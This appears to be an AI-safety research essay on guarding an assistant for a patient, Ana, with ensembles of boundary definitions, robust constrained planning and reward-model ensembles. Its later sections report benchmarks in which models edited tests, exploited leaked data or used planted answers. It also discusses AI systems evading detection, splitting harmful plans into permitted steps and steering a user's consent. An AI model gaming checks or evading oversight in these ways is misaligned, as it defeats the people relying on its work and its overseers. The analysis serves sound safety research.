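| Baseline | Waiting, if the pipe failed by itself | Waiting, if the system damaged the pipe yesterday |
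|---|---|---|
| Starting state | a change | a change |
| Inaction | no change | a change |
| Stepwise inaction | no change | no change |

The stepwise baseline avoids both faults from the conveyor belts, but it gives the system no reason to repair its own damage. Krakovna and colleagues partly address this by having the system forecast what would follow from an action if it did nothing afterwards, so that it incurs the penalty for the leak when it damages the pipe. That helps only if the system foresaw the leak. If it didn't, it can do nothing today without penalty, although most people would hold it responsible for the gas.

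### When the default is dangerous

All of these comparisons with inaction assume that inaction is fairly harmless. This isn't true for a controller already driving a car on a winding road. The car will leave the road if the controller sends no steering command, or at the next bend if it repeats its last one.

An acts-only rule would permit the controller to let go of the wheel. The stepwise baseline has a less obvious fault, which is that it compares each action with a crash, so anything the controller does to the passengers short of a crash may look like an improvement. A harmless default for a car would be to slow down, signal and stop somewhere safe, but this takes skill and depends on the traffic, and the car might block an ambulance. So the default is itself a plan, which designers have to write, test and judge against the carvings like any other.

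The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues described in 2026 has the same limitation. They compare releasing an answer with withholding it, and assume that withholding is the conservative option. They acknowledge that the threshold needs a separate analysis when withholding is itself risky. If the guardrail checks actions instead of answers, designers need a conservative default action or policy to fall back on.

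Suppose an action adds ten percentage points to the probability that Ana is injured. If her risk is otherwise 1%, the action raises it to 11% and the log-odds rise by 2.5. If gas is already leaking and her risk is 30%, the action raises it to 40% and the log-odds rise by only 0.44. With a threshold of 1 on the increase in log-odds, the guardrail blocks the action when there is no leak but permits it when there is one.

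Bengio and colleagues define a predictor's danger as the extra risk it causes compared with never answering. A predictor that never answers therefore has zero danger by definition, even if one warning about the gas would have saved Ana's life. This definition is reasonable for their purpose, which is to show that a predictor doesn't cause harm through its answers, but it doesn't make silence safe for a system whose job includes watching the gas alarm.

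Ana could remove her own dilemma by agreeing in advance that the gas company may enter if the alarm sounds. But her consent wouldn't cover a leak in the flat below, where the pipe runs through the kitchen of a neighbour who has never heard of the system.

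## What an optimizer finds among the permitted actions

Somebody wrote out the options in Ana's case by hand, but a capable system would search an enormous number of plans and carry out the one that scores highest on its task. Under the any-flag rule, it searches the permitted plans. Nearly all of these are harmless, but Ana is safe only if the highest-scoring one is.

### Patching a happiness machine

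If designers forbid an optimizer's favourite plan, it will tend to choose the most similar plan that the prohibition fails to cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of the field, explains it with a story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable it thinks of more options, and its programmers add a penalty for each bad one:

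| The AI plans to | The programmers penalize |
|---|---|
| give people heroin | the AI giving people heroin |
| give them cocaine instead | the AI giving people any drug on the official list |
| invent a happiness drug that isn't on the list | the AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| build a separate machine to give people heroin | any machine forcing heroin on people |
| pay humans to do it | anyone giving people such drugs against their will |
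| advertise heroin so that people take it willingly | AIs persuading people to use drugs |

The AI then goes back to taking out the rubbish, and all seems well. It keeps improving until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. At that point it finds that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates, which no penalty covers.

After each patch, the AI behaves well only until it becomes capable enough to think of the next bad plan. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch was broad enough.

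Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three conditions:

- **A search driven by consequences.** The AI chooses plans because they lead to its goal, or searches in some other way that can turn up a similar plan when the first is blocked.
- **A rich domain.** Designers can't be sure they have described every relevant plan near the forbidden one. In noughts and crosses they can, so a ban on the centre square works as intended.
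- **No complete specification of value.** Chess is rich too, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching its idea of good play.

People sometimes do the same with laws. When a government bans a profitable practice, businesses that expect to be safe if they obey the letter of the law often switch to one that barely complies.

Ana's system meets all three conditions. It searches for plans that reduce hospital admissions, and it can act through phones, relatives, shops and bus companies. The third condition holds by design, because boundaries were appealing as a way to avoid specifying what Ana values. A commenter in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, a discussion of davidad's plan, doubted that any finite set of rules could ensure humanity's survival. The commenter didn't prove this, but Yudkowsky's story shows how a finite list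 could fail.

### Christiano's reply

In the comments on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the concern about the nearest unblocked strategy basically sensible, but he thinks people are unlikely to build a system that maximizes X while ruling out some bad solutions with an improvised penalty, "because that looks totally doomed". He argues that if people can't explicitly define what they want, they have to build a system that doesn't maximize any explicitly defined quantity. Researchers who dismiss the concern may expect advanced AI to work in some other way.

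Yudkowsky suggests that the underlying disagreement is about whether advanced systems will be consequentialists, or will maximize something over a rich space of options. He thinks they will. He expects Christiano to answer that "approval agents", which choose actions their overseers would approve of, are an exception, but he bets that they would no longer look like one if their design were specified in more detail.

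Christiano's objection applies to the any-flag rule when designers attach it to a maximizer. "Minimize Ana's admissions without crossing any of these boundaries" has the form he calls doomed, however carefully designers choose the boundaries. The objection is weaker if the system proposes plans without searching hard for the highest score. Yudkowsky prefers to confine an AI to approved kinds of plan instead of banning bad ones.

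### Learning the general rule from the patches

Perhaps an AI could work out what a list of prohibitions has in common. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and then a red one. The post suggests giving the robot the prohibitions as examples and letting it infer that it shouldn't break vases at all. In the ambitious version, the robot would infer "don't imprison small children" from examples such as "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings".

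One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white vases. Another replied that this reasoning fails when the unwanted rule is the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may be a simpler explanation of the data than any description of what they were rewarding. The post's author later said he no longer really agreed with the post.

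Designers could still safely add the inferred rule to the ensemble as one more carving. It might catch something like the bus plan, and under the any-flag rule it can't permit anything the other carvings forbid. But an inferred rule depends on its examples, so it may well miss the kinds of harm that everyone who wrote the examples missed.

### When search meets a shared blind spot

An ensemble is stronger than the patches in Yudkowsky's story because all its prohibitions apply from the start. A harmful plan has to get past every carving at once. The harmful plans that do so make up the shared blind spot. If U(a) is the score of plan a, the system chooses

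a* = the plan in P(B) with the highest U(a).

If one plan in the blind spot scores higher than every harmless permitted plan, the system will choose it, however many harmless plans there are. The existence of such a plan therefore matters more than the size of the blind spot.

Suppose there are one million useful but harmful plans and five carvings, each of which misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, the number that pass is

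1,000,000 × 0.1⁵ = 10.

Another five carvings of the same quality would reduce this to 0.0001, so probably none would pass. But suppose one harmful plan in 10,000 escapes every carving for the same reason, such as affecting Ana only through strangers. Then 100 harmful plans pass, even if the designers add 50 more carvings that also overlook effects through strangers.

Random testing would probably not reveal the problem. A test of 300 randomly chosen violations has about a 97% chance of including none that all the definitions miss for the same reason. But the system's search isn't random, and it may favor harmful plans because they skip the effort of protecting people.

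Suppose the permitted set contains those 100 harmful plans and 100,000 harmless ones. A plan picked at random is harmful about 0.1% of the time. Suppose also that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with the harmful plans averaging two standard deviations higher. The highest-scoring plan is then harmful about 58% of the time. If the system considers ten times as many plans of each kind, the figure rises to about 82%, although the proportion of harmful plans hasn't changed. If the original set instead contains only ten harmful plans, the figure falls from 58% to about 10%. Permitting fewer harmful plans therefore helps, but a stronger search can cancel much of the benefit.

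Bengio and colleagues remark in their 2026 safety argument that a definition of harm able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They don't need one that good because their predictor is disinterested, unlike a system that searches for ways to reduce Ana's admissions.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Designers may use language models to apply the definitions, for instance by giving each model a description of a boundary and asking whether a plan crosses it. The size of the shared blind spot then depends partly on how often the models fail on the same plans.

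*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) offers a rough indication from a different task, comparing 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

A rule that needs only one flag fails when every model is wrong, and all 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If their mistakes had been independent, they would all have been wrong on only 0.003%, even if each model had been wrong half the time. Knowing Colombian law is very different from recognizing a boundary violation, so these rates don't carry over to Ana's system. But they suggest that its designers shouldn't assume mistakes are independent.

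Using better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are substantially more correlated among models that are individually accurate, and among those that share a developer or base architecture. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that the most accurate models form the best ensemble if their errors are independent, but not always if their errors are correlated. In one of its examples, an ensemble averaging 72% accuracy answers correctly because it mixes model families, while one averaging 81% answers incorrectly because nearly all its members come from the same family and make the same mistake.

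### A fifth carving for Ana

The plan to have Ana's bus stop dropped is in the shared blind spot of her four carvings. After discovering this, her designers might add a fifth carving:

5. **Her plans and options.** The boundary also takes in what Ana intends to do and the means she relies on to do it, such as the bus and her friend's lifts.

The fifth carving flags both the bus plan and the message telling her friend that she no longer needs lifts. But the first four still forbid the other acts in Ana's table, so the system is permitted only to do nothing about the leak. If omissions also count as violations, it has no permitted option.

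The new definition of the boundary could also cause problems in everyday situations. Taken literally, it would count booking the last seat on a coach for Ana's brother as a violation if Ana might have wanted the seat. The definition would have to specify how much loss of opportunity counts as a violation.

A system told to reduce Ana's hospital admissions could still ask the hospital to record her short stays as "observation" instead. Her admissions would fall, but she would be just as ill as before. The plan doesn't interfere with her body, home, phone, household or options, and it may not wrong her at all. It fails to help her because reducing admissions was a badly chosen goal, which a list of boundaries can't correct.

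### Crossings divided into small steps

A harmful plan can also pass if each of its steps is acceptable by itself. Suppose Ana has agreed that the system may move an appointment by one day without asking. If it moves the same appointment sixty times, it postpones her treatment by two months. For a carving b and steps a₁ to aₙ, it's possible that

V_b(a₁) = V_b(a₂) = … = V_b(aₙ) = 0, but V_b(all n steps together) = 1.

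A system can split a boundary crossing into permitted steps without being designed to do so. If it searches over sequences of actions while the rule checks each action separately, the sequences that pass include some that together cross the boundary.

Bengio and colleagues set a threshold, α, on how far a single released answer may raise the log-odds of harm. A second limit, A_safe, applies to the whole trajectory, meaning everything the guarded system releases, compared with a system that never answers. They point out that meeting the first limit doesn't guarantee meeting the second, since many acceptable releases could add up to a larger effect.

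For example, suppose a hundred actions each raise the log-odds of an injury by 0.05. With α = 1, each one passes easily. If the increases add up, they total 5, which raises Ana's risk from 1% to 60%. A limit of 1 on the whole trajectory would keep her risk below about 2.7%.

For a fixed period, designers could divide the total allowance among the actions or track how much the system has used. Each method has a drawback. If ordinary reminders each add 0.001, a thousand of them exhaust an allowance of 1, and the system must stop reminding her. If the allowance resets each month, the system can spread a crossing over several months. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such schedules to future work.

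They also give an example of gradual influence, in which a chatbot damages the mental health of many users while their predictor acts as its guardrail. The harm might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If training had an independent 1% chance of producing each of these errors, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present the figure as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

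The figure concerns how rarely training would give a guardrail that particular pattern of errors by accident. An optimizer can look for whatever errors the guardrail already has, so it doesn't need a particular pattern. Bengio and colleagues say their argument doesn't cover adversarial queries or the safety of agents built around their predictor.

### Changing the person or the evidence

Carvings can also give different verdicts later because the facts they depend on have changed. Write V_b(a; s) for carving b's verdict on action a in situation s. An early action may pass and lead to a new situation s′ in which

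V_b(a; s) = 1, but V_b(a; s′) = 0.

The set of permitted actions can grow even if nobody removes a definition of the boundary, because a crossing counts as a violation only if Ana hasn't allowed it. Suppose she lets the system send her reminders, and over a year she gives up her own ways of keeping track. If it then offers to manage all her appointments, she may agree because she no longer feels able to manage without it. Cancelling an appointment would have been a violation a year earlier, but now she has authorized it.

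The same can happen to boundary definitions that models learn from people's judgements, if the system has influenced the people who supply the labels. It can also happen when the system affects the record of harm instead of the harm itself.

Designers could judge a long plan by the carvings and consent in force before it began, so that a later agreement produced by the plan wouldn't count. But people change their minds for good reasons. After a year Ana may really prefer to leave her calendar to the system, and a rule that ignored this would treat her as unable to decide. Somebody independent, such as her nurse, could ask her without the system's involvement. That seems better than accepting every new agreement or ignoring them all, though it relies on the nurse noticing how dependent Ana has become.

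The predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe trains on a fixed dataset, so training can't reward it for influencing people. But an agent that uses such a predictor as a guardrail could still gain from changing what Ana agrees to.

### How often current models exploit gaps

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that language models often exploit gaps between a task's wording and its evident purpose. The tests below use ordinary instructions, not sets of carvings, and their designers created the gaps deliberately. They therefore measure how readily models exploit a gap but can't show how many gaps a set of carvings would have.

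Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave models programming tasks in which the tests contradicted the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so any solution that passed had broken the instructions. GPT-5 passed on 76% of the tasks in one set of realistic software problems, 54% in another and 2.9% in a set of smaller exercises.

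Some models edited the tests despite the prohibition. Others left the tests alone but wrote code that gave the wrong answers the tests required. This resembles a nearest unblocked strategy, since it obeys the stated ban but defeats its purpose. Making the tests read-only prevented the editing but not the other ways of cheating. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

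Zhong and colleagues also let models stop and ask for human help. This lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The result suggests that some systems will ask for help instead of cheating if they are allowed to, which matters when a rule often blocks their actions. Ana's system needs a permitted way to report that it can't complete a task, but at present the rule forbids even a text message to her.

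In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested whether models take shortcuts they don't need. They gave seven agents data for building a predictive model. The data had a flaw that could raise the public score but wouldn't help on new data. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training and test data, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. Across all tasks, agents exploited such flaws in 57.1% of runs. A rule that explicitly warned against this lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points on average, and one model exploited the flaws more often with the rule.

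The wider test in Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, covers ten kinds of work, including mathematics, protein design and board games. In most of its tasks, the context makes clear that the agent should do its own work, and a planted clue leads to an answer or other forbidden help. Finding the clue doesn't count as cheating, but using it to open the answer does. The overall scores of nine agents ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. (One of the ten categories measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's views, so these are not purely shares of runs.)

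GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both older models, found fewer of the clues than several current agents and used fewer of those they found. This fits Yudkowsky's story, in which more capable systems notice more options. But Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest agents in the test, cheated least, so greater capability doesn't always mean more cheating.

Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions reduced GPT-6 Astra's cheating score from 47.4% to 2.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9% to 58.9%. An agent that nearly stops cheating when told to isn't behaving like an optimizer that takes the highest-scoring plan whatever its instructions. The arithmetic for a shared blind spot may therefore be too pessimistic about some current models. But Phan and colleagues warn that a low cheating score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they planted.

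Cheating can also obscure how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks and normally counts cheating as failure. For METR, cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The estimate depended greatly on how METR treated these attempts:

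| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so it seems that every recorded attempt at those tasks involved cheating. If models are generally more likely to use forbidden routes on long, difficult tasks, a set of carvings tested only on short tasks will look safer than it is.

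METR found it somewhat reassuring that much of the misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. If later models seemed to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Ana's designers would have a similar problem if the number of flags fell over time. The system might be proposing fewer harmful plans, or its search might have moved to harmful plans that none of the carvings flag.

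## Planning for the worst of several reward or constraint models

A system that checks steps only individually can still cross a boundary through a series of steps that each pass, so the whole plan must be checked too. Engineers and computer scientists have long studied how to plan a sequence of actions when several models of the world, or of the goal, are plausible. The any-flag rule is a special case of their mathematics.

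### One decision process, several models

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of

- a set of states s, which might describe where Ana is and what her calendar contains,
- a set of actions a,
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s,
- a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state, and
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

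A policy π gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. Its value is the expected total

R(π) = E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …].

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything that will matter later. If Ana's system is allowed to move an appointment by one day, the state must record the original date. Otherwise, no definition of the boundary could distinguish the sixtieth one-day move from the first.

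A robust MDP replaces the single model with a set 𝓜 of plausible ones and looks for the policy whose lowest value is highest:

max over π of ( min over M in 𝓜 of R(π, M) ).

The idea of planning for the worst model in a set dates back to 1973, and Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published influential treatments in 2005. It works like a game in which the planner announces a policy and an opponent then picks the model under which that policy does worst. In an exercise in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) asks readers to show that if the set contains the true model with probability 95%, the policy earns at least its calculated worst-case value with at least that probability. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent plans in the same way, over a set of models chosen by posterior probability.

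A robust constrained MDP adds limits. Let C(π, M) be the expected total cost of policy π under model M, calculated like the value but with costs in place of rewards. A policy is then allowed only if

C(π, M) ≤ d for every M in 𝓜.

### The any-flag rule as a limit of zero

Suppose the models agree about what each action leads to and differ only about where Ana's boundary lies. Let each carving b charge a cost of 1 for an action it flags and 0 for any other, and set the limit d to zero. The constraint becomes

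E[V_b(s₀, a₀) + γ V_b(s₁, a₁) + γ² V_b(s₂, a₂) + …] ≤ 0 for every b in B.

These costs are never negative, so the total is zero only if the policy has no chance of taking a flagged action. Requiring a total of zero therefore applies the any-flag rule to a whole policy instead of a single action.

A limit above zero would let the system comply by choosing at random. Suppose it must choose once between two acts, one that counts as a violation only under carving 1 and the other only under carving 2. If it tosses a coin, the chance of a violation is ½ under each carving, which meets a limit of ½, but whichever act it takes is certain to be a violation under one of them. Tossing a coin would not help it meet a limit of zero.

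The zero limit also makes the system plan ahead. Suppose that once gas is leaking, every option, including waiting, counts as a violation under some plausible definition of the boundary. If servicing the pipe beforehand would prevent a leak, the constraint favours a policy that does so. But if every policy leaves even a one-in-a-billion chance of a leak, no policy satisfies the constraint, and the system would be unable to act because of a situation it will almost certainly never face. Designers would need a separate rule for such states, or a probability below which the planner ignores them.

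In a small world, finding the best allowed policy is easy. Let μ(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The planner can then solve

maximize Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)
subject to Σ μ(s, a) V_b(s, a) ≤ 0 for every b in B,

along with equations ensuring that some policy could actually produce those frequencies. Everything here is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. Grand-Clément gives a similar program for a finite list of reward models. Problems where only the costs are uncertain are known as "cost-robust", a term that *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) uses.

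Each extra definition of the boundary adds only one line to the program. The number of states is a much bigger obstacle, because nobody could list every possible condition of Ana's home, phone and calendar.

### Choosing the worst case separately in each state

Planning is harder when the models disagree about what actions lead to. Grand-Clément shows that for general sets of models, even calculating the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. The usual remedy is to assume rectangularity, which allows the worst case to be chosen separately in each state.

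A stronger version of the assumption also separates the choices by action. According to *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026), the environment can then observe the agent's action before it chooses how to respond. The planner can work out the value v(s) of each state from the values of the states that might follow:

v(s) = max over a of ( r(s, a) + γ · min over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ).

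The minimum covers only the probabilities for that state and action, so the planner doesn't need to track what the opponent chose elsewhere. Grand-Clément proves that this kind of recursive planning gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set of models, together with all mixtures of its members, is rectangular.

Rectangularity can make a planner more cautious than any single model warrants. Suppose Ana needs two buses to reach a clinic, one from home and one from an interchange. Exactly one of the two drivers is new, but nobody knows which, and a new driver misses the stop half the time. If Ana misses either bus, she misses the visit. The two states are "at home" and "at the interchange", and there is no discounting.

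| Model | First bus stops | Second bus stops | Ana reaches the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driver is new | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Second driver is new | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Worst case in each state | 50% | 50% | 25% |

A visit is worth 100 points and a telephone consultation 40. Taking the buses is worth 50 points under either model, so a planner that considers each model as a whole sends Ana by bus. A rectangular planner plans for two new drivers, although there is only one, so it values the buses at 25 points and chooses the telephone.

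The any-flag rule avoids this problem because its limit is zero. If every carving's total is zero, no carving flags any step, so picking the strictest carving separately at each step still gives zero. The problem returns with a higher limit. Suppose the limit is 1, one carving flags only the first step of a plan, and another flags only the second. Without discounting, each carving's total is 1, so the plan passes under both, but picking the strictest carving at each step gives a total of 2 and rules the plan out.

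A planner can sometimes escape the worst case by learning which model is true. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an action leads to a good state under one model and a bad state under the other. The best policy without memory tosses a coin every time and obtains half the possible reward. A policy with memory tosses a coin once, observes the resulting state and chooses correctly from then on. Ana's system could learn about the bus drivers this way, but not about the carvings, because they all predict the same events.

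### Keeping constraints under uncertain dynamics

The any-flag guarantee assumes the system foresees the effects of its actions. Robust constrained methods are for cases where designers know the constraint but not what each action will do, as with the software update that might erase Ana's calendar. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) require a policy to satisfy each constraint under the worst dynamics in the set considered possible.

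A common way to solve constrained problems is to put a price on violations. The planner maximizes

reward − λ × (amount by which the policy misses the limit),

and adjusts the price λ until the policy meets the limit. In ordinary constrained MDPs, under certain regularity conditions, the right price makes the priced problem exactly as valuable as the original one. This property is called strong duality. Ma and colleagues prove that it can fail once the dynamics are uncertain, using an example with two states and one unknown transition probability. They note that methods based on prices might still find the best policy, but the usual argument that they will no longer applies.

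*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) combines the main cost and the weighted constraint costs into a single cost, so the resulting problem has no separate constraints.

Ma and colleagues adapt an earlier method, CRPO, which doesn't put penalty weights on the constraints. CRPO improves the reward while the constraints hold and otherwise reduces the violation of a constraint. The new version uses worst-case values for both the reward and the constraints. They prove that, under mild regularity conditions, it converges to a nearly optimal policy that meets the constraints. In tests on a grid world and the mountain car problem, in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, their algorithm remained safe under the uncertain dynamics, while the original CRPO could violate the constraints in the worst case.

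These are small simulations, and the theory assumes that someone can calculate worst-case values. The proof also covers only dynamics inside the chosen set. *Fuz-RL* (2026) builds its set from nested levels around a best-guess model, each allowing larger deviations than the last. Someone still has to decide where the outermost level ends, much like deciding which definitions of the boundary are plausible.

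A penalty would be unsuitable for Ana's boundary even if strong duality held, because a large enough reduction in hospital admissions could outweigh any finite penalty for deleting her appointments. With a limit of zero, the planner can instead remove every flagged action. It then removes any action that might lead to a state with no actions left, and repeats this step until nothing changes.

### Inferring what the designer left out

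All these methods start with a set of models that somebody has supplied. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) instead derive the set from the flawed reward function a designer wrote, which they call the proxy. They treat the proxy only as evidence of what she wants, and as good evidence only about the situations she had in mind.

The robot assumes that the designer chose a proxy that works well in the training environment:

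P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour the proxy produces in training).

The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the possible true rewards. If two of them would make the same behaviour look equally good in training, the proxy gives no evidence for one over the other. The robot samples candidate rewards from the posterior, finds the lowest total reward that any of them gives each route, and chooses the route for which that total is highest.

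The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid of dirt, grass and target squares. An engineer, Alice, wants her robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. Her training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which she didn't think to account for. Since no training map contains lava, every possible reward for lava is equally consistent with the reward function she wrote, including very negative ones. A robot that plans for the worst candidate therefore goes around the lava.

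Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often a robot entered lava. In the simplest version of the experiment, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of ground, and the proxy reward was chosen at random. A robot that followed the proxy literally often drove through the lava, whereas the cautious robot reliably avoided it. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps lava looked like a target to one and like grass to the other. The cautious robot went to squares that both sensors identified as targets, much as the any-flag rule permits only actions that every plausible definition of the boundary allows.

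In the harder versions, the robot received no indicator for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. The proxy gave +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When Alice fitted her proxy directly to 1,000 sampled observations, the cautious robot still avoided lava well. When she first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse. The classifier had no lava category and sometimes labeled lava a target, so the mistake occurred before any reward was calculated.

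This approach could help with the badly chosen goal of reducing Ana's admissions. If the designers had only reminders and check-ups in mind when they wrote the goal, it would be poor evidence of whether they would accept cancelling bus stops or recording her stays as "observation". Some candidate rewards would penalize both actions, so the system would avoid them even though no one had written a carving for either. But this works only if the candidates include something close to what the designers want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if Lavaland described the ground by its colour values, probably no reward in their simple class would represent the true one well.

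Their robot would also avoid a new kind of square containing a pot of gold. They expected that using the posterior well would depend mainly on asking the designer further questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) continues in this direction by combining a cautious planner with active questioning. Ana's system could ask the designers or her nurse about an unfamiliar plan, which would avoid the text message that the phone carving forbids.

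A preliminary experiment in the 2017 paper complicates the case against rectangularity. The robot can look for the worst candidate over a whole route, or separately at every step. The second method is more conservative because a different candidate can be the worst at each step, like the new driver who appears on both buses, but it avoided lava much more reliably. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this happened because they sampled few candidates. Judging whole routes requires a single candidate that is right about every type of ground, while judging steps requires only one suitable candidate for each type. Carvings are often partial in the same way, since whoever wrote the phone carving may have thought carefully about phones and hardly at all about doors.

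### Why scores need a common zero

Taking the lowest of several scores makes sense only if the scores are comparable. Suppose two reward models score two actions for Ana's system:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind Ana of her appointment | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Move the appointment | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The system moves the appointment, because 3 is higher than 2. If we add 10 to both of model 1's scores, its score for moving the appointment is still 4 points higher than its score for the reminder, so a system that used model 1 alone would behave as before. But model 2 now gives the lower score for both actions, 5 for the reminder and 3 for the move, so the system sends the reminder. Multiplying model 1's scores by ten has the same effect.

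Reward models for language models often have this problem. People usually train them on pairs of answers, and the model's prediction of which answer a person will prefer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, explain that one can therefore add any constant to all the scores for a given prompt without changing the predictions. If different models settle on different constants, the minimum and the median across them are meaningless. Their remedy is an extra term in training,

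η × (score of preferred answer + score of rejected answer)²,

with a small positive η, which pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Models trained on separately labelled answers, such as "factual" or "not factual", don't need this correction.

But when designers choose a common zero, they also choose a default action. In Ana's table, if they subtract each model's score for the reminder, so that the reminder is worth 0 under both models, moving the appointment scores 4 and −2. Its lower score is below 0, so the system sends the reminder. If they make moving the appointment worth 0 instead, the reminder scores −4 and 2, and the system moves the appointment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that the option set to zero wins unless the alternative scores higher under every candidate model.

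Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three ways of setting the constant in each candidate reward function. If the starting state is worth zero, the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly. If the average behaviour from training is worth zero, the robot tries to do something familiar. The third method compares each route with all other possible routes under the same candidate. The second method worked best in Lavaland, probably because the training and test maps were so similar, and the researchers expected the best choice to depend on the situation. Regret-based rules, which compare each option with the best one available under the same model, also remove the constant.

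Binary flags avoid the problem because 0 means that the action doesn't cross the boundary, whichever carving is used. Designers still have to judge where to put the zero, but they do this when they set each carving's tolerance for small crossings. Flags don't record severity, though, which is why they couldn't settle the gas leak. To treat a deleted hospital appointment as worse than an unwanted text message, designers would need to score the severity of each crossing on a scale that means the same for the phone and body carvings. They would have to decide, for example, how many unwanted texts are as bad as one unwanted touch.

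## Experiments with ensembles of reward models for language models

Developers of language models already use graded scores of this kind, and researchers have tested whether an ensemble of scoring models is harder to exploit than a single one. Their experiments concern answer quality, not boundaries, but they show how reliable ensembles remain when another system optimizes against them.

### Reward models and overoptimization

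A reward model is a language model that developers train on pairs of answers to give a higher score to the answer people preferred. They can then use the scores in two main ways.

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers train the model to write answers that score highly, usually with an algorithm called PPO that makes many small updates.

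Both methods push towards answers that the reward model may score incorrectly. Suppose raters slightly preferred longer reminders for Ana because those tended to include the clinic's address. The reward model might learn to reward length itself, and a system trained on its scores could end up sending her reminders that fill several screens. This is an example of overoptimization, in which the score and the true quality rise together at first, but then the score keeps rising while the quality falls.

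To limit overoptimization, developers usually penalize the model for drifting from where it started. They train it on

score − β × ln(probability of the answer now ÷ probability of the answer at the start).

If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, so the penalty is 0.023 with β = 0.01 and 0.46 with β = 0.2. The average of this logarithm over the model's answers is the KL divergence, the usual measure of how much training has changed a model.

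### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose k reward models give an answer the scores R₁ to R_k. Researchers have mostly compared three combinations:

- the mean of the scores,
- the minimum, also called worst-case optimization, and
- the variance-penalized score, which is the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ is a weight the designers choose.

Here is an invented example with five models and λ = 0.5:

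| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

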